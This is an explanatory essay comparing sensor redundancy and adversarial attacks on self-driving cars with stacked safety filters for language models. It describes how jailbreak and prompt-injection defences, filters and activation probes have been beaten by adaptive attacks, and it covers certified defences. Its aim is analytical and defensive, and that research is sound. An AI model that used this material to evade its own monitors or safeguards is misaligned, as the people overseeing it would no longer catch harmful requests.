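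It is hard to prove by testing that two subsystems are independent enough. In their most favourable scenario, Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that testing a perception system directly would take 1.5 trillion labelled frames and cost more than €1 trillion. Two independent subsystems would reduce that to 52 million frames, but with a correlation of just 0.01 between them the number would be about 37 billion. Showing that the correlation is low enough takes about as many frames as testing the whole system directly. A company that tests less because it has redundant subsystems is therefore relying largely on the physical argument for independence, which is reasonable evidence but can't rule out shared causes of failure that nobody has thought of.

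Some faults arise between the sensors and the driving software. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives as examples software that delays or freezes data before fusion, and calibration faults that shift the position of everything a sensor reports. Each sensor can still appear to work normally on its own. Two separate subsystems avoid some of these faults, but they may still share a clock or a power supply.

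### One object for every sensor

All these calculations concern accidents. Cao and colleagues asked whether an attacker could make one object that a camera and a LiDAR would both miss. A sticker changes an object's colour, which LiDAR barely registers, and an attacker who aims a laser at the LiDAR must also attack the camera at the same time. Changing the object's shape affects both sensors because it moves the points the LiDAR measures and alters the shading the camera records.

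The researchers started with a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone. At each step, their program calculated how the object would look to the camera and to the LiDAR, then moved points on its surface to make both detectors less likely to find it. LiDAR software commonly groups the points it measures into small boxes of space and works with totals for each box. A point is either inside a box or outside it, which gives the program no gradient to follow, so they replaced that sharp boundary with a smooth approximation. They limited each movement to 2 centimetres in any direction.

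Researchers tested a cone, a bench and a child's toy car, each shaped to evade detection, against four combinations of camera and LiDAR detectors from two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware. They inserted each object digitally into 100 recorded road scenes and counted a success only when both detectors missed it. Success rates ranged from 91% to 100%. Both detectors missed the designed cone in all 100 scenes, but missed a cone distorted at random by a similar average amount in only 8% of scenes.

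The difference between 8% and 100% shows why average failure rates understate the risk from an attacker. β measures how often two sensors fail together on the objects they normally encounter, but an attacker can choose an object on which both fail nearly every time. In a simulator, a car running Apollo hit the cone designed to fool both sensors in all 100 runs and stopped for a normal cone in all 100.

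The physical evidence is less complete. The researchers drove a car with a roof-mounted LiDAR around a 75-centimetre printed cube, and the software missed the cube in 107 of 108 frames. It also missed an ordinary box of the same size in 15 of 99. They later lost access to the car, so they tested both sensors together on a model road, using a cone at about one-seventh scale. Both sensors missed the cone at 18 of 20 positions, and at 17 of 20 with a LiDAR detector the cone had not been designed to fool. Nobody has tested the attack at full size on a complete car, and the researchers had white-box access. The best of the simple defences they tried still let the attack succeed 66% of the time, even though the attack had not been adapted to the defence.

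A car could have an excellent average record and still hit such a cone every time, because the cones are almost never on the road. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, two of the three Mobileye researchers behind the 2017 proposal, now accept that averages aren't enough, although their concern isn't limited to attacks. Their 2024 paper, *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, requires a failure rate at least as good as human drivers' and the elimination of "unreasonable risk". The developer has to say publicly where reasonable risk ends, and would have to decide whether the risk from a printed traffic cone is reasonable.

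Cao and colleagues suggested that radar might make their attack harder. *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on camera, LiDAR and radar together, using pieces of cardboard carrying metal foil and a coloured pattern. The foil deflects radar waves away from the car, the pattern misleads the camera, and the board changes the LiDAR's points. In a test with a real vehicle, two small boards continuously hid the car in front from its perception system. This attack also assumed full knowledge of the fusion system, and the boards had to be at calculated positions and angles. Adding radar therefore made the attack harder but not impossible.

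An attacker may not need to fool every sensor. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) describes attacks on camera-LiDAR fusion through the camera alone. They are possible because a fused network learns how much weight to give each sensor. The weak point is more obvious in what Zhu and colleagues call cascaded fusion, where one sensor picks out regions that may contain an object and the others examine only those regions. If the first sensor misses a pedestrian, the others may never examine the area where the pedestrian is.

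False data from one sensor can also match the data from the other. A box around an object in a camera image shows the object's direction but not its exact distance, so false LiDAR points at various distances along that direction can agree with the image. Gupta and Passerone describe this as a "frustum attack", named after the wedge of space that the box covers. A check that tests only whether the sensors agree would accept the false points.

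### Lasers, mirrors and tape

LiDAR calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return:

distance = (speed of light × delay) / 2

An attacker can spoof a LiDAR by sending laser pulses into the sensor, which then records points where there is nothing. To create a convincing false car, the attacker has to place many points accurately, and a timing error of 10 nanoseconds moves a point by 1.5 metres. Older LiDARs fire on a regular schedule, which lets the attacker synchronise with them. Many newer ones vary the timing at random, and some give their pulses a recognisable pattern, or "fingerprint".

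Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues tested older and newer LiDARs in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2024). According to the survey *Navigating Threats* (2024), the newer LiDARs' features made it hard to inject a chosen shape, but the researchers found an attack that makes real objects disappear and needs no synchronisation. It sends pulses much more frequently than the LiDAR does, so nearly every measurement picks up a false return. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes the resulting data as almost random noise. Existing countermeasures did not reliably prevent the software from missing pedestrians, so the paper's proposed defence uses the full returning light signal, before the sensor reduces it to points.

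Random timing therefore blocks most appearing attacks that rely on carefully drawn false objects, but not this hiding attack. The defence is still useful because a car is more likely to notice that its LiDAR is producing noise than to notice that a realistic car is false. Mobileye's separate subsystems have an advantage here, because the camera subsystem can keep the car driving when the LiDAR fails, whereas a system built around one fused model may have to stop. This helps only if the car recognises the failure and the cameras are working.

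An attacker can avoid the timing problem with a mirror. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) shows that flat mirrors placed in a scene can mislead LiDAR without electronics. The echo comes from the sensor's own pulse, so it has the right timing and fingerprint. A mirror may fool the camera too, since it also reflects visible light.

Researchers from Munich presented another low-tech method at the VehicleSec conference in August 2026. The security blogger Denis Laskov explains in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (2026) that the attacker sticks a special tape over the camera or the LiDAR. This works on either sensor because both are optical and sit on the outside of the car. But the attacker has to touch each car, whereas a cone in the road threatens every car that passes. A manufacturer could also have the car check its sensors for obstructions before setting off.

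A better cross-check uses a sensor that doesn't depend on the scene. Many self-driving systems estimate their position by matching successive LiDAR scans, and *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide et al., 2026) shows that false points can shift that estimate, even in cities. The paper's defence compares the estimate with readings from the car's inertial sensors, which measure its acceleration and rotation. Lasers and mirrors in the road don't affect those readings. Inertial errors build up over time, so the check works best over short distances, and it can't detect whether a pedestrian is ahead.

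### Filters that read the same text

A language model developer who stacks several safeguard classifiers relies on the same multiplication as Mobileye. Suppose two classifiers each miss 5% of harmful requests. If they fail independently, both miss 25 harmful requests in 10,000. If a tenth of each classifier's misses have a common cause, the beta-factor formula gives 70 in 10,000. If half do, it gives 256, which is about half the 500 that one classifier would miss alone.

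β is probably high for two input classifiers, because they read exactly the same words, whereas a camera and a LiDAR receive different physical signals. Developers also tend to build classifiers from general language models, as Meta did with Llama Guard, which is based on Llama 2. In the experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues, separate training data reduced shared errors much more than a different design did. Language models from different companies learn from much of the same internet text, so buying a second filter from another company may help less than it seems.

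*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar the mistakes of more than 350 models are. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random from three wrong options. Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve. If that trend continues, β will rise as developers upgrade their filters, even though each filter gets better on its own.

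The 60% figure measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so it isn't a value of β. A filter that can only allow or block has one way to miss an attack, so two filters that both miss it always make the same error. The developer needs to know how many attacks get past both filters, and can measure this only by running both on the same attacks. Some of those attacks should be designed to beat the pair, for the same reason that randomly dented cones were a poor test of Apollo.

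Attacks that transfer between models give some idea of how much the models' weaknesses overlap. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used small open models to design strings of gibberish, then tried them on commercial models. The strings often worked on GPT-3.5 but only about 2% of the time on Claude 2. Although the models are old and the attack is well known, this difference suggests that a developer can reduce β by choosing filters that fail on different attacks, even if one filter is slightly less accurate overall.

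Researchers have defeated stacked filters one layer at a time. Developers can make this harder by giving the same refusal no matter which filter blocked the request, so that an attacker doesn't learn how far they got.

Each additional filter also wrongly blocks some harmless requests. If two filters each block 1% of these, and their errors are independent, together they block nearly 2%. The best pair would therefore miss different attacks but wrongly block the same harmless requests. Wrongly refusing a question usually does far less harm than braking for nothing on a motorway, so a developer can often let any single filter block a request, while a car maker might need a majority of sensors to agree before the car brakes.

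### What would count as a different sensor

An output filter checks the model's answer, which the attacker doesn't write. He can disguise his request in many ways, but the answer has to contain information he can use. He may ask for an encoded answer, so the filter has to be able to decode whatever encodings the model can use. Nikolić and colleagues found that some disguises also make the answer less accurate. An output filter is therefore more independent of an input filter than a second input filter would be, even if both filters use the same underlying model. It is less useful against an answer that is dangerous only as part of a larger project.

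Activation probes look inside the model. While a model processes text it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and a probe is a small classifier that reads them. The simplest kind calculates a weighted sum:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights learned from examples, and b is a constant. The developer flags a conversation when the score passes a threshold. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues found that probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, while using roughly a millionth of the computation.

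Probes could also catch disguised requests that the main model understands but a separate classifier may not. To answer a disguised request, the model has to work out what it means, and some sign of that meaning should appear in its activations. But the attacker's text produces those activations, so the attacker still has some influence over them. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024), Bailey, Serrano and colleagues designed attacks that often cut a probe's detection rate from 100% to zero while the jailbreak still worked 90% of the time. These attacks required access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have when the developer keeps the weights private. On a harder task, writing database queries, evading detection also made the model perform worse. A probe is thus a partly independent sensor, probably more useful for a closed model than for an open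 one.

Account history is the closest equivalent to a car's inertial sensors, because nothing in the current prompt can change it. A request that looks innocent alone may look suspicious after thirty refusals on the same subject, or when several accounts with one payment card send versions of it. The developer can also compare an account's behaviour with the purpose its owner gave when applying for access. But a new user has no history, and an attacker can split his questions among several accounts or several companies' models. A pattern also tends to emerge only after the model has given some answers, so account history is better for stopping a long project than a single dangerous reply.

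## Defences that were broken, and what mathematical certificates add

Activation probes worked well until researchers designed attacks to evade them. Many earlier defences against adversarial examples failed in the same way. A mathematical proof that a defence works could end this pattern, because it would also cover attacks that nobody has invented yet. Researchers have produced such proofs for images and text, but the proofs for text cover much less of what attackers actually do.

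### From image defences to language models

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine image defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine claimed security against white-box attackers but offered no proof. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients. They made the gradient useless to an attacker, for example by adding a processing step that has no gradient or by altering each image at random. Inputs that fooled the classifier still existed, but the usual way of finding them no longer worked. An attacker can replace the step that has no gradient with a smooth approximation, as Cao and colleagues did with the boxes in LiDAR software, or average over many random alterations.

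Designers then began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still got past thirteen published defences whose designers had attempted such tests. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that evaluators can't automate adaptive testing and have to tune the attack to each defence.

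Language model researchers largely repeated the mistake by testing defences on fixed sets of old attack prompts, or with general-purpose search programs that took no account of the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tried adaptive attacks on twelve recent defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

Their automated attacks run in a loop. A program proposes some prompts, scores the target's responses, keeps the most promising prompts and uses them to produce the next batch. The results were:

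| Approach | Defence | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret test | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |
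| | MELON | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design |

Attackers can succeed more often when they know how a defence works, as happened with MELON. This defence runs the model a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions both times. An attack that ignored this check still succeeded 76% of the time, and one designed to evade it succeeded 95% of the time.

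Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of defences and scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human attackers succeeded in all of them. A case counted as a human success if any participant broke the defence. This collective result still matters to developers, because one person can publish a working jailbreak for everyone else to use.

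These tests were deliberately hard on the defences. The attackers had large computing budgets, and the program that attacked the filters could see each filter's confidence score, which a commercial service can hide. Ten of the twelve defences faced prompt injection and only two faced jailbreaks, so the paper contains less evidence about jailbreaks than its headline figure suggests. The percentages are also not comparable with each other, because the researchers mostly kept each defence's original benchmark. But the gap between near zero and above 90% is too large for these details to explain. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of protection, because they are easy to install and block unsophisticated attackers.

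*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) has since set out a more standardised, reproducible test procedure, so that a difference between two scores reflects the systems and not how they were measured. It also reports that models with safety training remain vulnerable to jailbreaks. A shared benchmark makes products easier to compare, but developers can train on any test they know about, so a good score can't replace testing a defence with an attack designed for it.

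### Training on attacks

Adversarial training is the main defence for images that has held up under adaptive attack. The developer attacks the model throughout its training and teaches it the right answers to the altered images. In the notation used earlier for attacks, it solves:

minimise over θ the average, over training images, of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part of the training method finds the worst permitted change to each image, and the outer part adjusts the model to cope with it. The CIFAR10 model that labelled 46% of images correctly under white-box attack was trained this way. An ordinary model gets almost none right under the same attack, so this is a real gain, although the trained model still mislabels more than half the images.

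Mądry and colleagues' robust model classified about 87% of unaltered images correctly, compared with about 95% for the same design with ordinary training. They used seven attack steps for each training step, so training took roughly eight times as much computation. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds that a robust model may also need to be much larger, which would require still more computation. The protection also extends only to the kind of change in S, so training against faint changes to every pixel does not prepare a model for stickers.

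The inner step, finding an attack to train on, takes far more computation for text than for images. Zou and colleagues produced strings of gibberish with the best-known automated attack, which takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for a single string of about 20 tokens. No developer could run that many queries for every training example. The defences that Nasr and colleagues tested were instead trained on a stock of attacks generated with less computation. MetaSecAlign cut the success rate of a fixed set of attacks to 2%, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. Image models trained on attacks computed in advance had failed in the same way.

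This kind of training still helps against people who copy old jailbreaks from the internet (they may well be the majority), but it helps much less against someone willing to search for a new one.

### A proof against patches

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change within a stated set can alter a model's output on a given input. It is unrelated to a regulator's certificate, which covers a whole vehicle design. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) presents a defence that provides robustness certificates for image classifiers against adversarial patches. The attacker may print anything on one square patch, up to a stated size, and place it anywhere in the image.

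PatchCleanser covers parts of the image with blank squares, called masks, so that at least one of them hides the whole patch. If the patch is p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each mask must have a width of:

m = p + s − 1

The main test used images 224 pixels wide, and a patch covering 2% of the image is 32 pixels wide. With masks starting every 33 pixels, each mask must be 64 pixels wide for one of them to cover the whole patch wherever it is. A patch that starts anywhere from pixel 0 to pixel 32 lies entirely under the mask covering pixels 0 to 63. If it starts at pixel 33, the next mask covers it. Six positions across and six down make 36 masks.

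The defence then works as follows:

1. Classify 36 copies of the image, each with a different mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. If they don't, take each mask whose label differs from the majority. Leave it in place and add each of the 36 masks in turn as a second one. If all of these labels match the label from the single mask, return that label.
3. If no minority label passes this test, return the majority label.

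To find out whether PatchCleanser will work on a particular photograph, an engineer classifies a clean copy with a known label under every pair of masks. There are 630 pairs of different masks and 36 cases in which both masks are in the same place, for 666 predictions in total. If all 666 are correct, no permitted patch can make PatchCleanser mislabel that photograph.

The proof considers each way of returning a label separately. If an attacker adds a patch to the photograph, one of the 36 masks covers it completely. That masked copy is identical to the clean photograph under the same mask, which the classifier is known to label correctly. The classifier therefore can't give all 36 copies the same wrong label, so step 1 can't return a wrong label.

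In step 2, suppose a mask that leaves some of the patch visible produces a wrong minority label. One of the second masks will cover the patch, leaving a clean photograph under two masks. The classifier labels that photograph correctly, which contradicts the wrong label, so the wrong label fails the test.

A wrong majority label cannot win by default in step 3. If the majority label is wrong, the correct label is in the minority. When the first mask covers the patch, the classifier gives the correct label whatever second mask the defence adds, so the correct label passes in step 2 and the defence never reaches step 3.

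This argument holds whatever the attacker prints on the patch. It holds even if the attacker knows the defence and the classifier completely, so there is no need to try adaptive attacks within the stated limits.

On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, the best version of PatchCleanser labelled 83.9% of unaltered images correctly, less than one percentage point below the same classifier without the defence. It certified 62.1% of images against a patch covering 2% of the image, while the best earlier method certified 26.0%. The other 37.9% have no guarantee and may or may not be vulnerable.

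The guarantee depends on the assumed size and number of patches. With two patches, each covering 1% of the image, the certified share fell to 45.8% in a smaller test, compared with 63.2% for one patch of the same total area. The proof does not cover patches larger than the engineer assumed. The defence is also slow. With 36 masks, Xiang and colleagues needed about 672 milliseconds per image, while a camera running at 30 frames per second allows about 33. Using fewer, larger masks cut the time to 79 milliseconds but also lowered the certified share to 44.3%. A car could run the defence on only some frames or on several processors at once.

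### Certificates on traffic signs

Traffic signs are harder to certify than ImageNet photographs, which usually show a large object that is still recognisable with part of it covered. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports results for PatchCleanser on German signs. With ordinary training, it certified only 1.7% of images for a small network and 4.8% for a larger one. A mask over the centre of a speed limit sign can hide the digits, making signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same. For the small network, PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed limit images.

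Retraining both networks on signs covered by pairs of masks, concentrated on the centre, raised the certified share to 53.5% and 60.0%. The guarantee still holds because the proof applies to any classifier. On unaltered signs, the larger network's accuracy with the defence fell from 96.1% to 93.7%.

The researchers also tested actual patches, designed to fool the networks without the defence. Adding PatchCleanser to the larger network with ordinary training slightly lowered its accuracy on patched signs, from 76.6% to 74.6%. With both the new training and PatchCleanser, the larger network reached 85.7%. The tests used 2,000 images with digitally added patches, and the researchers trained each network only once.

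If a patch covers the only part of a speed-limit sign that distinguishes 30 from 80, no amount of training will let a model read the limit from the image, and the car has to get it from another source, such as a map. A stop sign is probably easier to protect because its shape and colour also identify it. Road authorities could in principle make other signs easier to certify by putting the same information in more than one place.

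PatchCleanser gives one label to a whole image, and *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends it to images that need several labels, which is closer to a road scene. Neither draws boxes around objects as a car's detector does.

Engineers compute the 666 predictions on a clean test photograph, but a car's camera may deliver a picture that already contains a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proved that the earlier masking methods can't certify any picture in which a patch has already changed the classifier's own answer. The defence may still recover the right label, but the car can't tell that it has. MRCert uses combinations of up to four masks to certify such pictures, and reached 35.1% on ImageNet for a patch 16 pixels wide. A certificate issued on the road would be more useful to a car than an average from a test set, because the car could slow down or check its map whenever the certificate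 was missing.

### The vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing protects against a faint change spread over the whole image. The defence makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel in each copy, and returns the label that the classifier chooses most often. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability that the classifier chooses the winning label on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the winner stays the same for any change to the image smaller than:

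R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel value.

The formula works because altering the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the classifier receives mostly the same pictures. In the worst case, the change lowers the winner's position on the bell curve by the size of δ divided by σ and raises the runner-up's by the same amount. The two positions meet when the size of δ reaches R. Nobody can prove a larger radius from these two probabilities alone, because the worst case does occur for some classifiers.

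If σ is 0.5 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, then R is 0.64. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so an attacker who spread a change of that size evenly could alter each value by only 0.0017, less than half of the smallest step in an ordinary digital image (1/255). A sticker that covers 1% of the image and changes its pixels by half their range has a size of about 19, far more than the certificate covers. More noise would increase R if the probabilities stayed the same, but it also makes the image harder to recognise, which lowers p_A.

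Attackers can exploit changes that fall outside the certified set but that people would not notice. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes a "Shadow Attack" on certified defences, which makes natural-looking changes larger than the certified radius and can obtain a certificate for the wrong label. The mathematics is still correct, but the certificate does not show that the label is right.

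### Erasing words from a prompt

A text filter can use the same idea as PatchCleanser by deleting possible attacks instead of covering them. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a version called erase-and-check. It assumes that the attacker adds up to d tokens to the end of a harmful request. The procedure runs a safety filter on the whole prompt, then deletes d tokens from the end one at a time, running the filter again after each deletion. If the filter flags any version, the procedure blocks the prompt. One of the versions must be the original request, so if the filter recognises that request as harmful, no addition of up to d tokens at the end can get it through.

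With Llama 2 as the filter, the certified detection rate was 92% on 520 harmful requests. A small classifier that the researchers trained for the task reached 100% on 120 harmful requests. With a limit of 20 added tokens, the Llama 2 version let through 97% of harmless prompts.

Protecting against 20 tokens at the end takes 21 checks. If the attacker can scatter tokens anywhere in the prompt, the procedure has to try every combination. For a 50-token prompt and up to three added tokens, that means:

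1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 = 20,876 checks

The terms count the ways of deleting zero, one, two and three tokens. For six scattered tokens, the total is about 18 million. On the researchers' test prompts, which must have been shorter, the small classifier took 4.6 seconds per prompt for four scattered tokens and 28 seconds for six. PatchCleanser avoids this growth because a patch is in one piece and its masks can extend well beyond it. Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scattered tokens, so the version that needs less computation covers the attacks known at the time. They also found that checking only 30% of the shortened versions caught more than 90% of attacks on the end of a prompt, though this partial check gives no guarantee.

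### Smoothing text

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023), a defence based on randomised smoothing, changes a small percentage of the characters in several copies of a prompt. The model answers every copy, and the defence returns an answer that agrees with the majority on whether to refuse. Attacks that use strings of gibberish are fragile, so random character changes usually disable them. Without the defence, these attacks succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, both small open models. SmoothLLM reduced both figures to below 1%.

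If each altered copy escapes the jailbreak with probability α, and the copies are independent, the chance that the defence succeeds with N copies is:

P(success) = the sum, from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N, of C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ

C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and α at 0.8, the defence succeeds 99.4% of the time. But to calculate α, Robey and colleagues had to assume that the attack always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed, and an attacker can choose an attack that violates this assumption. An attack that rewords the request in ordinary English still works after a few characters change, and SmoothLLM only halved its success rate against GPT-4 and Vicuna.

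The defence also needs one query for each copy of the prompt, typically no more than 20, while image smoothing needs hundreds or thousands. Altering the prompts made the models less accurate. Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. A modified version of the defence, which answers the original prompt if the vote indicates it is harmless, avoided the loss on another test.

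*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaced the all-or-nothing assumption with a probability that the attack still works after a given number of changes. This is more realistic, but someone has to measure the probability for each type of attack, and the paper covers only models with 7 billion parameters. Because the guarantee depends on measurements of known attacks, it is much closer to an ordinary test than to PatchCleanser's proof.

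A method from February 2026 doesn't need to assume that attacks are fragile. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, delete a random selection of tokens from each copy and prove a bound for a limited number of changed tokens. The principle is that some copies will contain nothing from the attacker. If a defence keeps k of n tokens and the attacker has changed r of them, the chance that a copy is free of the attack is:

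P(no changed token) = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

If each copy of a 50-token prompt keeps only 10 tokens, about half of the copies are free of the attack when the attacker has changed three tokens, but only 8% are when the attacker has changed ten. Few prompts make sense with four-fifths of their tokens missing, so Cheng and colleagues trained the model to work with incomplete text. On Llama 3, their defence cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2% and kept 94.1% of the model's usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for defences that altered characters.

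*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) analyses smoothing defences in general and reports success against adaptive attacks. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) proposes certificates for whole conversations. Image defences have been broken before, which is a reason to wait for attacks by other researchers before relying on any result that goes beyond the proof.

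### Why the proof covers less in text

A patch changes only part of a photograph, so however cleverly an attacker designs it, PatchCleanser recovers the answer from the rest. A jailbreaker writes the entire prompt and can translate the request, encode it or split it into innocent-looking questions. Deleting tokens then can't uncover the original request, because it is no longer in the text. Even if the jailbreaker leaves the request intact and adds a cover story, the story is likely to be longer than 20 tokens. The attacks that did well in Nasr and colleagues' tests were often ordinary, fluent text of this kind.

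The certificate for erase-and-check is also limited by the filter's mistakes. Its 92% is the share of harmful requests that the filter recognises when nobody has disguised them. The proof guarantees that a short addition won't lower this figure, but an attacker can still send one of the remaining 8% as it is. Even the small classifier's perfect score leaves some doubt, because 120 correct answers are compatible with a true miss rate of about 2.5%. All 120 requests also came from the same collection as the training examples, so they may resemble those examples more than a real attacker's requests would.

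An engineer can count PatchCleanser's errors because each test photograph has a correct label that people agree on. For text, the mathematics requires a precise substitute for "harmful". *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), which calculates worst cases for randomised defences, uses the probability that the model doesn't output the word "sure". A model that complies often begins with that word, but it can also give dangerous help without it.

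Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, avoided the problem of rewritten prompts by limiting the answers instead. Their method is for a chatbot with a narrow purpose, such as answering medical questions. A capable model proposes an answer y to the prompt x. A small "guide" model, trained only on medical text, then calculates how probable y is without seeing the prompt. The system accepts the answer only if:

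L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y)

Here L is the capable model's probability for the answer, G is the guide's, N is the answer's length in tokens, and k sets how strict the test is. If the system makes up to T attempts, its overall probability of giving the answer y is at most:

2^(kN) × T × G(y)

This limit doesn't depend on the prompt, so it holds for every prompt, including a complete rewrite. A model trained only on medical text assigns an extremely low probability to an answer about tax fraud, and the capable model can't raise that probability.

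With k set so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of proper answers, the limit was below one in ten billion for 95% of the off-topic answers tested. Stricter limits lowered the capable model's score on a medical benchmark. It scored 73.4% by itself, 66.7% with a limit of one in 100,000 on each off-topic answer in the test set, and 47.7% with a limit of one in ten billion.

The limit applies to one exact wording at a time. A dangerous explanation can be worded in an enormous number of slightly different ways, and the chance of getting at least one of them could be much higher than the chance of getting a particular one. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't add up the limits over all forbidden answers, and they use a finite sample. The guide also measures whether an answer is on topic, not whether it is safe. It can't reliably distinguish a correct dose from a fatal one, since both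 look like medical text.

This guarantee is still useful for a bank's or clinic's chatbot, because it makes the chatbot very unlikely to produce any particular piece of malware. But a guide trained on everything a general-purpose model may discuss would also assign fairly high probability to many dangerous answers.

Certificates may transfer better to prompt injection than to jailbreaks. If a model reads ten product reviews for a customer and an attacker wrote one of them, the attacker's text has clear boundaries, as a patch does in an image. Cheng and colleagues already divide a prompt into fixed parts and parts that an attacker can change. A developer could run the task with each review removed in turn and see whether the answer changes. The developer would need to know where each piece of outside text begins and ends, and assume that the attacker controls only a few of them. This wouldn't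 help if an attacker wrote the entirety of a single long document.

It is unclear whether any production car or commercial language model uses these kinds of robustness certificate, because manufacturers and AI developers rarely publish such details. The results for PatchCleanser come from benchmark photographs, and most of the certified text defences have results only for small models or narrow tasks. A car maker would have to make the masking about twenty times faster to run the most accurate version on every frame, and would still have no guarantee for about 40% of signs. The developer of a general-purpose model could more easily run 21 filter checks per prompt, but the checks would protect the model only against attackers who add a few words to a request that the filter already detects.

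## What vehicle standards and type approval require, and their counterparts for AI models

A robustness certificate covers one image or prompt at a time, but an authority has to decide whether a manufacturer may sell a whole car. In much of the world, the authority does this through type approval, which means checking a vehicle design against regulations before sales begin. Engineers prepare for those checks with industry standards, most of them voluntary. Some of these documents cover cars that misread the road and others cover attackers, but few cover attackers who cause a car to misread the road.

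### A leaf and a strip of tape

Suppose a wet leaf lengthens the middle bar of the 3 on a 35 mph sign, and a car's camera system reads it as 85. ISO 26262, the car industry's basic safety standard, deals with faults such as a broken wire or a software bug. This misreading involves no such fault, because the camera delivered a sharp picture and the neural network processed it as trained.

A later standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers failures of this kind. It deals with hazards that arise because a system's specification or performance isn't good enough for the situation, and it applies to functions that rely on complex sensors and algorithms to understand the surroundings. Engineers who follow it have to look for conditions that cause misreadings, which could include leaves on signs.

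If someone uses tape instead of the leaf, as McAfee's researchers did, the picture hardly changes, but the standard no longer applies because its scope excludes "cybersecurity threats". It covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, but that mostly means misuse by the car's own users, such as failing to watch the road. The tape falls under ISO/SAE 21434, the automotive cybersecurity standard, which requires a threat analysis. That analysis will cover tape only if someone on the security team thinks of it, and security teams are more used to considering keys, networks and software updates.

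The split is reasonable because accidents and attacks call for different estimates of risk. But some remedies, such as a map check or a better-trained network, help with both the leaf and the tape. If a company assigns the two to separate departments, each department may leave the problem to the other.

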